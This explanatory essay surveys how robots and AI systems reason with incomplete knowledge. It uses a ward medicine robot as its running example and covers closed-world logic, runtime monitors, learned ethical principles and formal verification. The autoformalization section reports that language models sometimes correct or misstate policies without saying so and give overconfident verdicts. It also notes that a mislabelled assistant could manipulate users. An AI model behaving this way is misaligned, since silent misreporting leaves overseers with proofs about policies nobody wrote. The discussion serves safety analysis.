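To explain how a proof can be useful even if it always depends on assumptions, John McCarthy (1989) separated two requirements. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, he imagines a program that directs planes to land at an airport. The first requirement is that the program gives the right instructions for the signals it receives, which people can prove from its text. The second is that the planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of any plane that isn't using the system. With a theory of all these things, people could prove that a program that meets the first requirement also meets the second.

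The same approach works for the smart home that evacuates people when it believes there is a fire. For the residents to get out, four things have to be true:

1. If there is a fire, the detector sends a signal.
2. If the detector sends a signal, `fire` enters the belief base.
3. If `fire` is in the belief base, the program orders an evacuation.
4. If the program orders an evacuation, people hear the alarm and can leave.

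The model checker established only the third. But if the house burns down with people inside, the theorem still helps investigators. If the house was running the verified program on working hardware, they can set aside the rules for choosing actions and look at the detector, its connection to the program, and the exits. Without the theorem, they would also have to consider whether some odd combination of settings had made the house ignore the fire.

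There is some evidence from ordinary software that faults turn up in the parts that proofs don't cover. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, reports that researchers who tested the partly verified compiler CompCert found bugs in its unverified parts. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, still test the code that their proofs take for granted, the kernel's speed, and whether it does what they intended. Paulson argues that every assumption has to be dealt with somehow, though not necessarily by proof, and that Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who wants to give up testing. McCarthy's draft comes close to that position. It says that the goal of verification is "to eliminate testing the program on cases", although it also lists several ways in which a verified program could still fail.

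Robots are a harder case than compilers because much more of what can go wrong lies outside the program. Barwise considered a computer easier to model than its surroundings and users. Nancy Leveson, whom the blogger egdaylight quotes, wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, a theorem about a robot's choices rules out a fairly small share of the possible causes of accidents.

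The method also requires someone to write down the assumptions. The designers at Thule could hardly have listed "the moon will not rise", because they hadn't thought of it. They could have written something broader, such as "only missiles produce echoes like these", which the moon would have shown to be false. Broad assumptions are therefore worth stating even when nobody can think of an exception, though it is harder to tell what to repair when one fails.

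Investigators can use all this only after something has gone wrong. Barwise pointed out that when the model behind a critical system is wrong, there may be nobody left to correct it. On a hospital ward somebody would be left, and could probably find the false fact, the missing rule or the missing word and protect the next patient, but only after Ann had fallen.

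## How can a robot reason about what it does not know?

When the medicine robot's knowledge base has no record of whether Ben is allergic to penicillin, the robot gives him the prescribed dose under the lenient rule, but under the strict rule it withholds the dose until somebody records that he has no allergy. Researchers have developed several more flexible methods, most of which let a program treat a fact as unknown rather than true or false.

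### Answers that hold in every possible case

The open-world assumption leaves open whether Ben is allergic to penicillin. To work out what still follows from its records, a program can in principle consider every complete description of the ward that agrees with them. Ben is allergic in some of these descriptions and not in others. An answer is *certain* if it is correct in all of them. "Ann is allergic to penicillin" is certain because it is on record, but neither "Ben is allergic" nor "Ben is not allergic" is certain. A robot that gives only medicines that are certainly safe would therefore not give Ben his penicillin.

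The strict rule gives the same result, but certain answers also use partial information. Suppose Ben's sister remembers that he is allergic to either penicillin or sulfa drugs, but not which. Reiter's closed-world assumption would turn this report into a contradiction. With certain answers, neither allergy is certain, but it is certain that Ben has at least one. The robot can therefore conclude that a treatment combining both drugs would be unsafe for him.

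This approach can take a lot of computation, because each undecided fact doubles the number of possible descriptions, and 20 such facts give more than a million. Practical programs avoid listing the descriptions, but their shortcuts either work only for restricted kinds of information or miss some answers that are certain. Staff also still have to record every negative result, as they do under the strict rule.

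### Declaring part of the record complete

Nurses ask a patient for all their allergies and write them down, rather than asking about 500 medicines one at a time. If penicillin is not on the resulting list, that suggests this patient can take it, but shows nothing about other patients. A *local closed-world* statement captures this by declaring the record complete on one named matter, such as this patient's allergies.

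Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, used such statements in a planner for a "softbot", a software robot that carried out tasks in the UNIX operating system. One UNIX command lists every file in a directory, so after running it the softbot could note that its list for that directory was complete. It looked up a fact in three steps:

1. If the fact is on record as true or false, return that answer.
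2. Otherwise, if a local closed-world statement covers the fact, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

For Ben, the statement might look like this:

```
complete(allergic(ben, M)).
```

Once a nurse has taken a full history and entered this line, the robot concludes that Ben is not allergic to penicillin and gives him the dose. Without the line, the answer is "unknown" and the robot withholds it. The line replaces 500 negative entries. It also separates two cases that looked identical in the original knowledge base, one where a nurse asked Ben and found no allergy and one where nobody asked. An inspector can read the list of these statements to see where the robot treats a missing entry as a "no".

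Keeping the statements up to date is harder. If the softbot knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it loses that complete knowledge because the length of the compressed file is unknown. It can also lose it when a file is moved into the directory, but not when one is moved out. Similarly, a robot that knows the allergies of everyone on the ward may lose that complete knowledge when a patient arrives, but not when one goes home.

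The planner assumed that its information was correct and that nothing changed without its knowledge. The softbot relaxed these assumptions a little by giving its beliefs expiry times. Expiry times would also be sensible for allergy histories, since people can develop new allergies.

Golden and colleagues ran the softbot on two sets of file-handling problems:

| Problems | Local closed-world statements | Plans examined | Steps executed | Seconds |
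|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 were solvable | yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| the same 22 | no | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| the same 14 | no | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without the statements, the softbot also ran out of time on nine of the problems. It kept gathering information it already had, and a typical file search included 16 unnecessary directory listings. The experiment measured efficiency, not safety, but hospital staff would soon stop using a ward robot that kept asking nurses the same question.

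*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni et al., 1997) developed the method further. Its algorithm sometimes returned "unknown" when the answer followed from the record, which for Ben would be the safer kind of mistake. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) removed this limitation and allowed more complicated statements, while keeping the computation manageable.

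Doherty and colleagues give the example of a drone that watches a region with a camera. The designers assume that it has seen every moving vehicle in view, except grey ones. That exception is there only because a designer thought to include it. The program concludes that the drone has seen a blue car that is moving in view. It returns "unknown" rather than "no" for a grey car, a green car that may not be moving, and a yellow car outside the region, because another sensor might have detected them.

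The main risk with local closure is that someone will falsely declare a record complete. If Ben arrives unconscious and a clerk marks his history as complete to get him through admissions, the robot will treat him exactly as it would under the lenient rule.

### Finding out before acting

Moore (1985) pointed out in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* that an agent without complete knowledge has to check both whether the physical conditions for a plan hold and whether the agent has the information it needs to carry the plan out. For the medicine robot, having penicillin in stock is a physical condition, and knowing whether Ben is allergic is a *knowledge precondition*.

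The robot can meet a knowledge precondition by *sensing*, which in this field includes asking questions:

```
ask whether Ben is allergic to penicillin
if no:   give him penicillin
if yes:  ask the doctor for another medicine
```

This is a *conditional* plan, because its later steps depend on what the robot finds out. A *conformant* plan is a fixed sequence of steps that has to work whatever the facts are, such as giving Ben a different antibiotic that is safe either way. If penicillin is the best treatment for everyone who tolerates it, only a conditional plan can give it to those patients and withhold it from the rest. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* states more generally that planners that can use sensing solve some problems that conformant planners cannot.

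The robot can also work out in advance that sensing will help. In an example from *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A*, a robot has to check a switch before starting a task so that it does not burn out. It does not know whether the switch is on, but it can show that it will be able to finish the task safely once it has checked.

Some hospital procedures do not fit neatly into these theories. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes a standard version in which each action may change either the world or the agent's knowledge, but not both. A skin test for penicillin allergy does both, because it puts a little of the drug into the patient and can occasionally cause a reaction. A designer could model the test as two actions, but would have to ensure that the planner accounts for the risk of a reaction.

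In this version, sensing also makes a fact *known*, so the answer has to be true. But Ben might be mistaken about his own allergies or unable to answer.

### Four values instead of two

Sometimes a robot has too many answers. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for computers that receive reports from several sources. Each statement has one of four values, depending on what the sources have reported. The last column of the table assumes that the designer allows a dose only when the value of "Ben is allergic to penicillin" is exactly "false":

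| Reports about Ben and penicillin | Value | Does he get the dose? |
|---|---|---|
| he is allergic | true | no |
| he is not allergic | false | yes |
| none | unknown | no |
| both | inconsistent | no |

The fourth value is useful if Ben's sister contradicts the nurse. With explicit negation, a contradiction about Ben leaves the whole program without an acceptable solution. In Belnap's logic, the contradiction affects only statements that depend on Ben's allergy, so the robot can keep giving Ann her medicines.

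In Belnap's logic, a statement joined by "and" can be plainly false even when neither half is. Suppose the reports about Ben's penicillin allergy conflict, and nobody has reported whether a new syrup contains penicillin. The statement "Ben is allergic to penicillin and the syrup contains it" is then plainly false. It counts as reported false because the nurse has denied the allergy, and a denial of either half is enough. It would count as reported true only if somebody had affirmed both halves, and nobody has affirmed that the syrup contains penicillin. A robot that gave Ben the syrup whenever this statement was false would therefore give it to him. To prevent this, the designer has to make the robot check the two halves separately.

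*Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (Majkić, 2026) proposes building robots on this logic. Under the *closed knowledge assumption*, the robot's database holds only facts with the value true, false or inconsistent, and any fact not in it is unknown. This has nearly the opposite effect of the closed-world assumption. With no entry for Ben, the robot concludes only that it does not know whether he is allergic. The assumption does not determine what the robot should do next, so the designer still needs a rule like the one in the table.

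Majkić wants robots to reason about their own ignorance. In Majkić's logic, if it is unknown whether Ben is allergic, then "I know that Ben is allergic" has the value unknown, and so does its negation. The negation therefore can't express "I do not know whether Ben is allergic". Majkić uses a different formula, which is true exactly when the value is unknown. A robot could use it to decide when to ask a nurse. For single facts, this formula adds little to explicit negation, because a program with two negations can already detect that it has no information either way.

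A more serious problem is that the robot's knowledge can only grow. Once a fact becomes inconsistent, it stays that way permanently. If Ben's sister contradicts the nurse and a specialist later proves the nurse right, the value is still "inconsistent", and a robot that requires "false" before giving penicillin will never give it to Ben. A fact can't go back to "unknown" either, so the robot can't record that an old allergy history is no longer reliable. Majkić suggests adding times to stored facts, which would let a robot record that Ben was on ward 1 in the morning and ward 2 in the afternoon, but does not give a procedure for withdrawing a mistaken entry.

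Majkić reports no robot built on the closed knowledge assumption and no experiments with it, and concedes that the assumption has had little impact on mainstream AI. Majkić also predicts that robots will be ethical and safe if people fix the meaning of their important concepts in advance, but this prediction remains untested.

### Acting, asking or waiting

None of these methods takes into account how likely the allergy is or how urgently Ben needs treatment. Probabilities can do both. Suppose the chance that Ben is allergic is p, and the designer measures harm in points, with 1,000 for giving penicillin to an allergic patient. These numbers are invented, as are the rest in this example. The robot has three options:

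- It can give the dose now, with an expected harm of 1,000 × p.
- It can ask Ben first. This causes some harm through delay, and one allergic patient in ten wrongly answers "no", which adds 100 × p.
- It can wait for a laboratory test in the morning, which removes the risk of a reaction but causes a longer delay.

Suppose that for a routine infection, the penalty is 5 points for the delay from asking and 40 for the delay until morning. In an emergency, suppose these penalties are 60 and 500.

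| Situation | Act | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine infection, p = 2% | 20 | 7 | 40 |
| Emergency, p = 2% | 20 | 62 | 500 |
| Emergency, p = 20% | 200 | 80 | 500 |

If the infection is routine, the robot should ask Ben about his allergies. In an emergency, it should give the dose at once unless he is unusually likely to be allergic. With the emergency figures, asking first and giving the dose at once are equally good when the probability p that he is allergic is about 6.7%. Following the lenient rule amounts to assuming that p is zero, and following the strict rule amounts to assuming that delay does no harm. Each rule is reasonable when its assumption is nearly true.

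This method requires somebody to supply the numbers. The probability might come from hospital records, but deciding how many points to assign to a delay is an ethical judgement, and an inspector could easily overlook it in a table of settings. The strict robot's makers can prove that it never gives a medicine without a recorded clearance, while the probabilistic robot's makers can prove only that it picks the option with the lowest expected harm according to its numbers.

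Planning several steps ahead is also much harder than comparing three options. In *Locally Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Merlin, Parikh and colleagues describe real-world robot planning as computationally intractable, partly because robots can observe only some of their surroundings. They simplify the problem by assuming that a robot fully observes any object within range of its sensors. This may be reasonable for cups on a table, but the robot's sensors will not detect Ben's allergy, even at close range.

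### People and things that nobody has listed

The hospital might have a second record for Ben under an old surname, and that record might mention the allergy. The calculation above leaves out this possibility unless the designer has allowed for it in p. An *open-universe* model includes it explicitly by assigning probabilities to how many objects there are and to whether two names refer to the same one, rather than starting with a fixed list of objects. If the model assigns a fairly high probability to Ben having another record, the robot has a reason to search for one before giving the dose.

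Such a model can also handle the visitor who never signed in. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unlisted person is in the corridor when the robot is about to shut the fire door, and that its camera misses one person in five. If the camera detects nobody, the chance that somebody is there falls to about 1%:

```
(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) = 0.0104
```

A robot with a closed list of people would put the chance of an unlisted person at zero before looking. The open-universe robot can decide whether a 1% chance is low enough for a heavy door, or look again from the other end. But it needs a sensible starting estimate of how often unlisted people are present, and the computation grows quickly with the number of possible objects.

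*Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization* (Kiesel, Burns et al., 2013) addresses the related problem of planning when a robot does not know which relevant objects exist. In hindsight optimization, the program generates many complete worlds that fit what it knows, plans in each as if that world were fully known, and then chooses the action that does best on average. In a later simulation, a navy ship using this method to protect cargo ships from an unknown number of hidden submarines began to patrol, although nobody had programmed it to.

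In its basic form, the method assigns too little value to asking questions. Each imagined world already specifies whether Ben is allergic, so asking him appears to waste time.

Other planners handle unlisted objects without probabilities. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* presents a way to represent incomplete knowledge when the set of objects is unknown or infinite. A robot could use such a representation to record that a corridor is empty.

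### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A proof about a robot depends on assumptions about its surroundings, and a *runtime monitor* checks some of them while the robot is working. For example, the proof that Bremner and colleagues' robot always chooses a task assumed that the robot's comparisons never form a cycle. A monitor can check this in a fraction of a second, far less time than the proof took, because it only has to examine the comparisons that occur.

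A monitor can check only what it can observe. It can't test the assumption that a smoke detector would respond to a fire, but it can check that the detector sends a "working" signal every minute. It also needs deadlines. Waiting can never disprove the assumption that a nurse will *eventually* answer the robot's question, because the nurse might still answer later. The monitor can, however, check whether a nurse answers within five minutes.

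A monitor that checks only the hospital's records would not reveal Ben's unrecorded allergy. One that measures his pulse and blood pressure might detect a reaction after the first few drops of penicillin and stop the drip. This would limit the harm, but Ben would still have received some of the drug.

An alarm means that the proof may no longer apply, not necessarily that anyone is in danger. The robot should still change what it is doing, but stopping could be dangerous, for instance halfway through lifting a patient. Designers therefore need to prepare a fallback for each stage of a task and prove that it is safe without the assumption that failed. The robot should also record the alarm, call someone, and wait for a person to approve its return to normal work. Too many false alarms would leave patients with unfinished treatment.

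### Mission orders for naval robots

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School has developed a method for checking the orders that commanders give to uncrewed vehicles. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area. Each goal can end in success, permanent failure, or the vehicle recognising that carrying on would violate a constraint, and the chart shows what the vehicle should do in each case. A constraint can also require the vehicle to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

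Software then checks the mission against an *ontology*, a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. For instance, it can check that each vehicle can carry out its goals. The group first used Prolog for these checks but rejected it as potentially undecidable. They now use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which makes the open-world assumption and does not assume that different names stand for different things.

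Brutzman and colleagues report that both features cause trouble. Their ontology requires every mission to start with exactly one goal. If an officer forgets to enter a starting goal, an open-world program doesn't report a mistake, because it can infer from the rule that one exists but hasn't been entered. If the officer enters two, the program may infer that they are the same goal under different names.

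The closed-world assumption suits mission orders better because the people who write an order decide what is in it, just as an airline decides which flights exist. In 2022 the group was exploring SHACL, a language that checks data as it stands and would report a missing starting goal as an error.

The vehicle has a different default once it is under way. It changes course on ethical grounds only if it *recognises* that it is about to violate a constraint, so it treats an unrecognised violation as no violation. This applies the closed-world assumption to danger, as the lenient rule for medicines does. Requiring a commander's approval before any lethal attack applies the assumption to safety instead. The vehicle has no separate outcome for cases where it can't tell whether it is about to violate a constraint, though a designer could have it treat doubt as a likely violation.

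The ontology's `canIdentify` relation records that a vehicle can recognise a coming violation of a particular constraint. Somebody has to enter this, and the check treats it as true. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the vehicle can interpret its situation well enough. This is a large assumption for one of the group's test missions, which involves a hospital ship and an electromagnetic decoy. If the vehicle mistakes the hospital ship for a warship, it can attack while following an order that passed every check.

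The group has also tested its mission control approach at sea with two underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries. Neither had ethical constraints in its software, so those trials are not evidence about how well the constraints work.

### Questions the robot cannot ask

The medicine robot can mark Ben's allergy as an open question because its vocabulary includes `allergic`, `ben` and `penicillin`. Suppose instead that the penicillin is contaminated and the vocabulary has no word for contamination. None of the robot's possible descriptions of the ward includes contamination, so it can classify a dose as "certainly safe" even though the dose would poison him. The closed knowledge assumption does not mark contamination as unknown, because the vocabulary cannot express any statement about it. An open-universe model can allow for unlisted objects, such as another vial, but it still cannot represent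 a property missing from its vocabulary.

Adding a catch-all predicate, such as `other_problem(vial)`, and leaving its value unknown would not help, because nobody could establish that a vial has no other problem of any kind. If the robot required such proof, it would never give anyone medicine, and if it didn't, the predicate would make no difference.

Monitors can help a little here. If three patients develop a fever soon after their doses, this violates the assumption that patients do not get worse after a safe dose. The robot can then stop and call a pharmacist, even though it cannot represent what is wrong.

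Majkić shows that a robot which has settled every question it can express in its vocabulary can learn nothing more until that vocabulary grows, and proposes that robots form new predicates from human language. Every fact about a new predicate would start as unknown. But if a robot has no predicate `contaminated` and has settled every question it can express about a vial, its list of open questions about the vial will be empty, whether nobody has tested the vial for contamination or a pharmacist has tested it and found it clean.

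## Can learned systems supply the symbols and keep the reasoning open to audit?

People wrote all of the ward robot's vocabulary, facts and rules, but forgot to include wet floors and contaminated vials. Machine learning could take over some of this work. A program could learn the ethical principle from people's judgements about examples. A network could translate camera images or written policies into symbols that readable rules can use. Or a program could learn a model of how the world responds to actions, and a verifier could check each action against that model. An audit would depend on how much of the result people can still read and whether the learned part is right.

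### Learning a principle from ethicists

Anderson and Anderson (2014) presented *GenEth*, a program that works out an ethical principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. They believe that ethicists agree about many cases even when they disagree about theory, and that machines should not decide cases on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

One example is a car that can take control from its driver. For each case, an ethicist scores both options on a few duties and says which option is better. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver in charge scores −1 and +1. The ethicist prefers taking control, which scores 2 points higher on staying in lane and 2 points lower on autonomy.

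GenEth starts with a principle that ranks all actions equally and tightens it case by case:

1. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should not interfere. GenEth now prefers an action only if it is at most 1 point worse for autonomy.
2. The drifting driver doesn't fit this principle, because taking control is 2 points worse for autonomy. GenEth adds an alternative: it also prefers an action that is at least 1 point better at staying in lane. It also restricts the original condition to actions that are at most 1 point worse at staying in lane.
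3. GenEth continues in this way until the principle gives the ethicist's answer in every case.

After six cases, the principle amounted to this, where "better" means by at least 1 point and "not much worse" means by at most 1 point:

```
prefer an action if it is
    better at staying in lane, or
    better at preventing collisions, or
    better at preventing imminent harm to people, or
    better at keeping to the speed limit
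        and not much worse at preventing imminent harm, or
    not much worse on lane, autonomy, speed or imminent harm.
```

An inspector can find a serious mistake in this principle just by reading it. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane. If the car took control, it would return to its own lane and hit the child. Under the principle, leaving the driver in charge is preferable because it prevents harm. But taking control also counts as preferable, because the principle's first line mentions only the lane and puts no limit on harm. Since each action is preferable to the other, GenEth treats them as equally good. The principle fits all six training cases, but in none of them does staying in lane conflict with people's safety. An ethicist could repair the principle by entering the child's case.

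GenEth can also detect some gaps in its vocabulary. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or use a finer scale. It can't detect a missing duty until two verdicts clash.

Anderson and Anderson tested a program's principles for four kinds of dilemma by putting 28 questions to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%). One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time; without that person, the figure is 95 of 112 (85%). This is a good result, though about 60% of the questions came from the training cases.

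The test assumed that the scores were right. In one driving case, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. The car is supposed to detect this from the destination in its navigation system, so anyone who wanted to speed could enter a hospital's address. Dennis and Fisher report that GenEth later chose between six actions for a simulated NAO robot, such as recharging or reminding a patient to take medicine. That robot also needed some way to fill in the scores.

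### Learning the probabilities

GenEth's scores do not include how likely an outcome is. *Tractable probabilistic models* do. They are circuits of additions and multiplications, and a program can learn them from data. A tiny one for penicillin, with invented numbers, might be:

```
P(reaction) = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001 = about 0.007
```

Here 2% of patients are allergic, 30% of those react to a dose, and 0.1% of the others do. Exact calculations can take impractically long in many probabilistic models, but these circuits can answer many questions in time proportional to their size. Some can also enforce logical rules by giving any situation that breaks a rule a probability of exactly zero.

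Hammond and Belle applied this approach to moral decisions in 2021. An expert wrote down which actions could cause which outcomes, and a program learned from data how likely each outcome was and how much people minded it. The program could then calculate which action would be least blameworthy. The preferences it learned closely matched people's after very little data.

This division of labour is sensible because the expert's part stays short enough to read. But if the expert leaves out a cause, such as contamination, the learned probabilities will not add it. A circuit with a million numbers would also be tedious to inspect, even if every number had a clear meaning. So far these models mostly lack ways to express obligations, or what one agent believes about another's beliefs.

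### A lie that protects a life

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using explicit ethical properties to guide an AI system's training as well as its decisions. The name refers to Alan Turing's idea of building a childlike machine and educating it. So far they have built only a small C program that chooses between proposed actions.

Each ethical property has a priority and a *violation predicate*, a test that returns 1 if an action violates the property and 0 otherwise. To compare two actions, the program counts each one's violations at the highest priority and selects the action with fewer. If the counts are equal, it moves to the next priority and repeats the comparison. Priority numbers give only an order, so a property with priority 100 is not twice as important as one with priority 50.

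In their main example, an attacker asks where somebody is:

| Property | Priority | Tell the truth | Give a false location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | violated | satisfied |
| Truthfulness | 50 | satisfied | violated |

The program chooses the lie, although nobody wrote a rule allowing lies that save lives. Its explanation still lists the lie as a violation of truthfulness, so an inspector can see what the program gave up and why.

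A designer can also make a property *hard*. The program ranks an action that violates a hard property below any action that doesn't, whatever else either action violates. In the published code, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life is not, so the program would endanger a life rather than discriminate. Many people would reject that priority, and the property table makes it easy to notice.

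If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports a tie so a person or another component can decide. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

### Fields that can only be true or false

The program describes each action with six fields, such as `deliberate_lie` and `endanger_human_life`. Each field is either true or false, so it cannot be set to "unknown".

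Suppose the robot can't tell whether the person asking is an attacker or a worried brother. If `endanger_human_life` is set to false for telling the truth, the truthful answer violates nothing, so the robot reveals the location. If it is set to true, the robot lies. The program would not report a tie in either case, because it reports ties when two actions have equal violations, not when a fact is missing.

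In C, if a programmer fills in only some of a record's fields when creating it, the rest become false. The program would then treat a danger that nobody entered as absent, as under the medicine robot's lenient rule. A designer could add a third value for unknown facts and, as with certain answers, let the robot act only if the same action is best whatever those facts turn out to be. Here the best action depends on who is asking, so the robot would have to find out.

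True-or-false fields also don't record how bad a violation is. Suppose one action would kill ten people, and another would badly injure one person and endanger their life. Both violate the properties that protect life and prohibit serious harm. If the second action also involved a lie, the program would choose the first.

The program is also limited to the actions the planner proposes, so it can miss a better one. For example, refusing to tell the attacker anything might violate neither property and so be better than both of the other options.

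Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantee depends on correct labels. In another of their examples, an assistant can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the relevant facts. The program chooses the facts only because the pressure is already labelled as manipulation. If the labelling component misses the manipulation, the program may reason without error and still manipulate the user. In a real conversation, a trained network would probably have to supply that label.

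### Translating rules into logic

Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could turn policy documents into candidate properties. Formal tools would check these for errors such as contradictions, and experts would approve the result. Several recent studies have measured how well models do this kind of translation.

Many model-written translations into logic fail harmlessly because they are not well-formed formulas, so a program rejects them. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), this happened to 1,288 of 3,000 translations. A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is more dangerous. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that translations into formal languages are usually correct in form but much less often correct in meaning, so verification based on them risks false assurance.

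*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) tested translating 20 real traffic rules into Prolog. Direct translation got 12 right, and starting from a restricted form of English got 11 right. A prompt that guided the model through four stages, including working out who does what in each rule, got 15 right. The sample is too small to rank the methods confidently, but even the best one got a quarter wrong.

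*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists typical translation mistakes, such as dropping a "not", confusing "all" with "some", reversing an "if", and inventing or omitting statements. Part of the list comes from an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students, so people find this hard too. A translator can also correct a faulty argument without saying so. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for unfaithful translation by altering steps of mathematical reasoning. If a model corrected a hospital's policy in this way, the resulting proof would apply to a better policy than the one the hospital had written.

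In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) distinguish choosing a vocabulary from translating sentences into it, and say that mixing the two makes studies hard to compare. On the ward, even a perfect translator could not express contamination, because the vocabulary has no word for it.

Another model could check the translations, but fixing everything it marked could still leave mistakes behind. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, gave eight models mathematical statements along with versions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The models had to match corresponding phrases and mark any that differed in meaning. GPT-6 Astra, the best at finding defects, judged whether a translation contained any mistake with a balanced accuracy of 93%. But it found every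 mistake in only 34% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more.

Feng and colleagues also withheld the surrounding text that settled what some statements meant. The correct verdict was then "undecidable", which Astra gave only 28% of the time. In 52 of 85 cases, Astra judged both readings correctly when the text settled the meaning, but gave a definite verdict every time without it.

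The same thing could easily happen with a hospital policy such as "give penicillin if the patient is not allergic". A model could translate it into the lenient rule, with `not allergic`, or the strict rule, with `-allergic`. Both fit the English, but they give different results for Ben. The model might well pick one without mentioning the other, though how often this happens may differ between hospital policies and mathematics.

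### Keeping uncertainty in the symbols

A network doesn't have to reduce everything to true or false before passing it to readable rules. In *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025), networks process the sensor data, and a symbolic layer stores a claim with three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For "Ben is allergic to penicillin", they might be:

| Situation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
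|---|---|---|---|
| nobody has asked | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben told a nurse that he is not | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| his sister and the nurse disagree | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

A single probability might be 50% in both the first and last cases, but the robot should ask Ben in the first and find out who is mistaken in the last.

Recording uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a robot will use it well. In the paper's example, an agent divides water among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. If the data about one community are highly uncertain, the agent may lower that community's priority. A community could therefore get less water because its sensors had broken, when the sensible response would be to send someone to look.

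The agent also keeps adjusting the weights of its obligations as it learns, so an inspector who approved them would have to check them again later. Lerma and Peñaloza describe how the agent would choose but report no measurements of its performance.

### Checking actions against a model of the world

The smart-home theorem says that the house will try to evacuate people if it believes there is a fire. A regulator would prefer a theorem about whether people get out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to get guarantees of this kind from three components:

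- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain unreadable, because the verifier can check its outputs. But people need to trust the world model, so ideally they should be able to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide, with an opaque trained simulator near the bottom, a causal model that experts have fully audited higher, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics higher still. They suggest that language models could write world models as programs for people to inspect.

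People are too complicated to model both accurately and readably. The proposal therefore allows a world model to list a range of things a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. Uber's software in Tempe could have assumed that any unidentified object might move in any direction at up to three metres a second, instead of guessing whether the woman was a vehicle or a bicycle. That range would have included her path even if the software never classified her correctly. But the car would also have slowed down for many harmless objects, and the assumption would not have covered anything the sensors missed.

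Another drawback of checking actions one at a time is that a series of permitted actions can still leave a task unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions of AI agents did not reliably lead them to complete their tasks safely.

### Does this only move the problem?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI. Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about a real situation.

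Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, made a similar objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves a system safe in a world model still has to show that the model matches the world, so they have "just moved" the problem "around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse specific threats.

One proposal the talk criticises is that DNA synthesisers should prove each sequence they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That is much more feasible, but if it works from a list of known pathogens, it again makes the closed-world assumption about danger by permitting everything not on the list.

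Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a safety proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

If ε is one in a million and the robot takes one step a second, this comes to about 92% over a day, which leaves up to an 8% chance each day that the guarantee fails. Somebody also has to justify the figure for ε with evidence from outside the model.

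They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but people might be unable to read such a system's own model. Their other reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This does not answer Hatfield-Dodds, whose objection was about showing that the assumptions are true.

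Progress since 2024 has been mixed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety by design as a priority but said that suitable world models were still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which programs learned simplified world models and measured the resulting error. The paper presents combining learning with verification as a vision for future agents.

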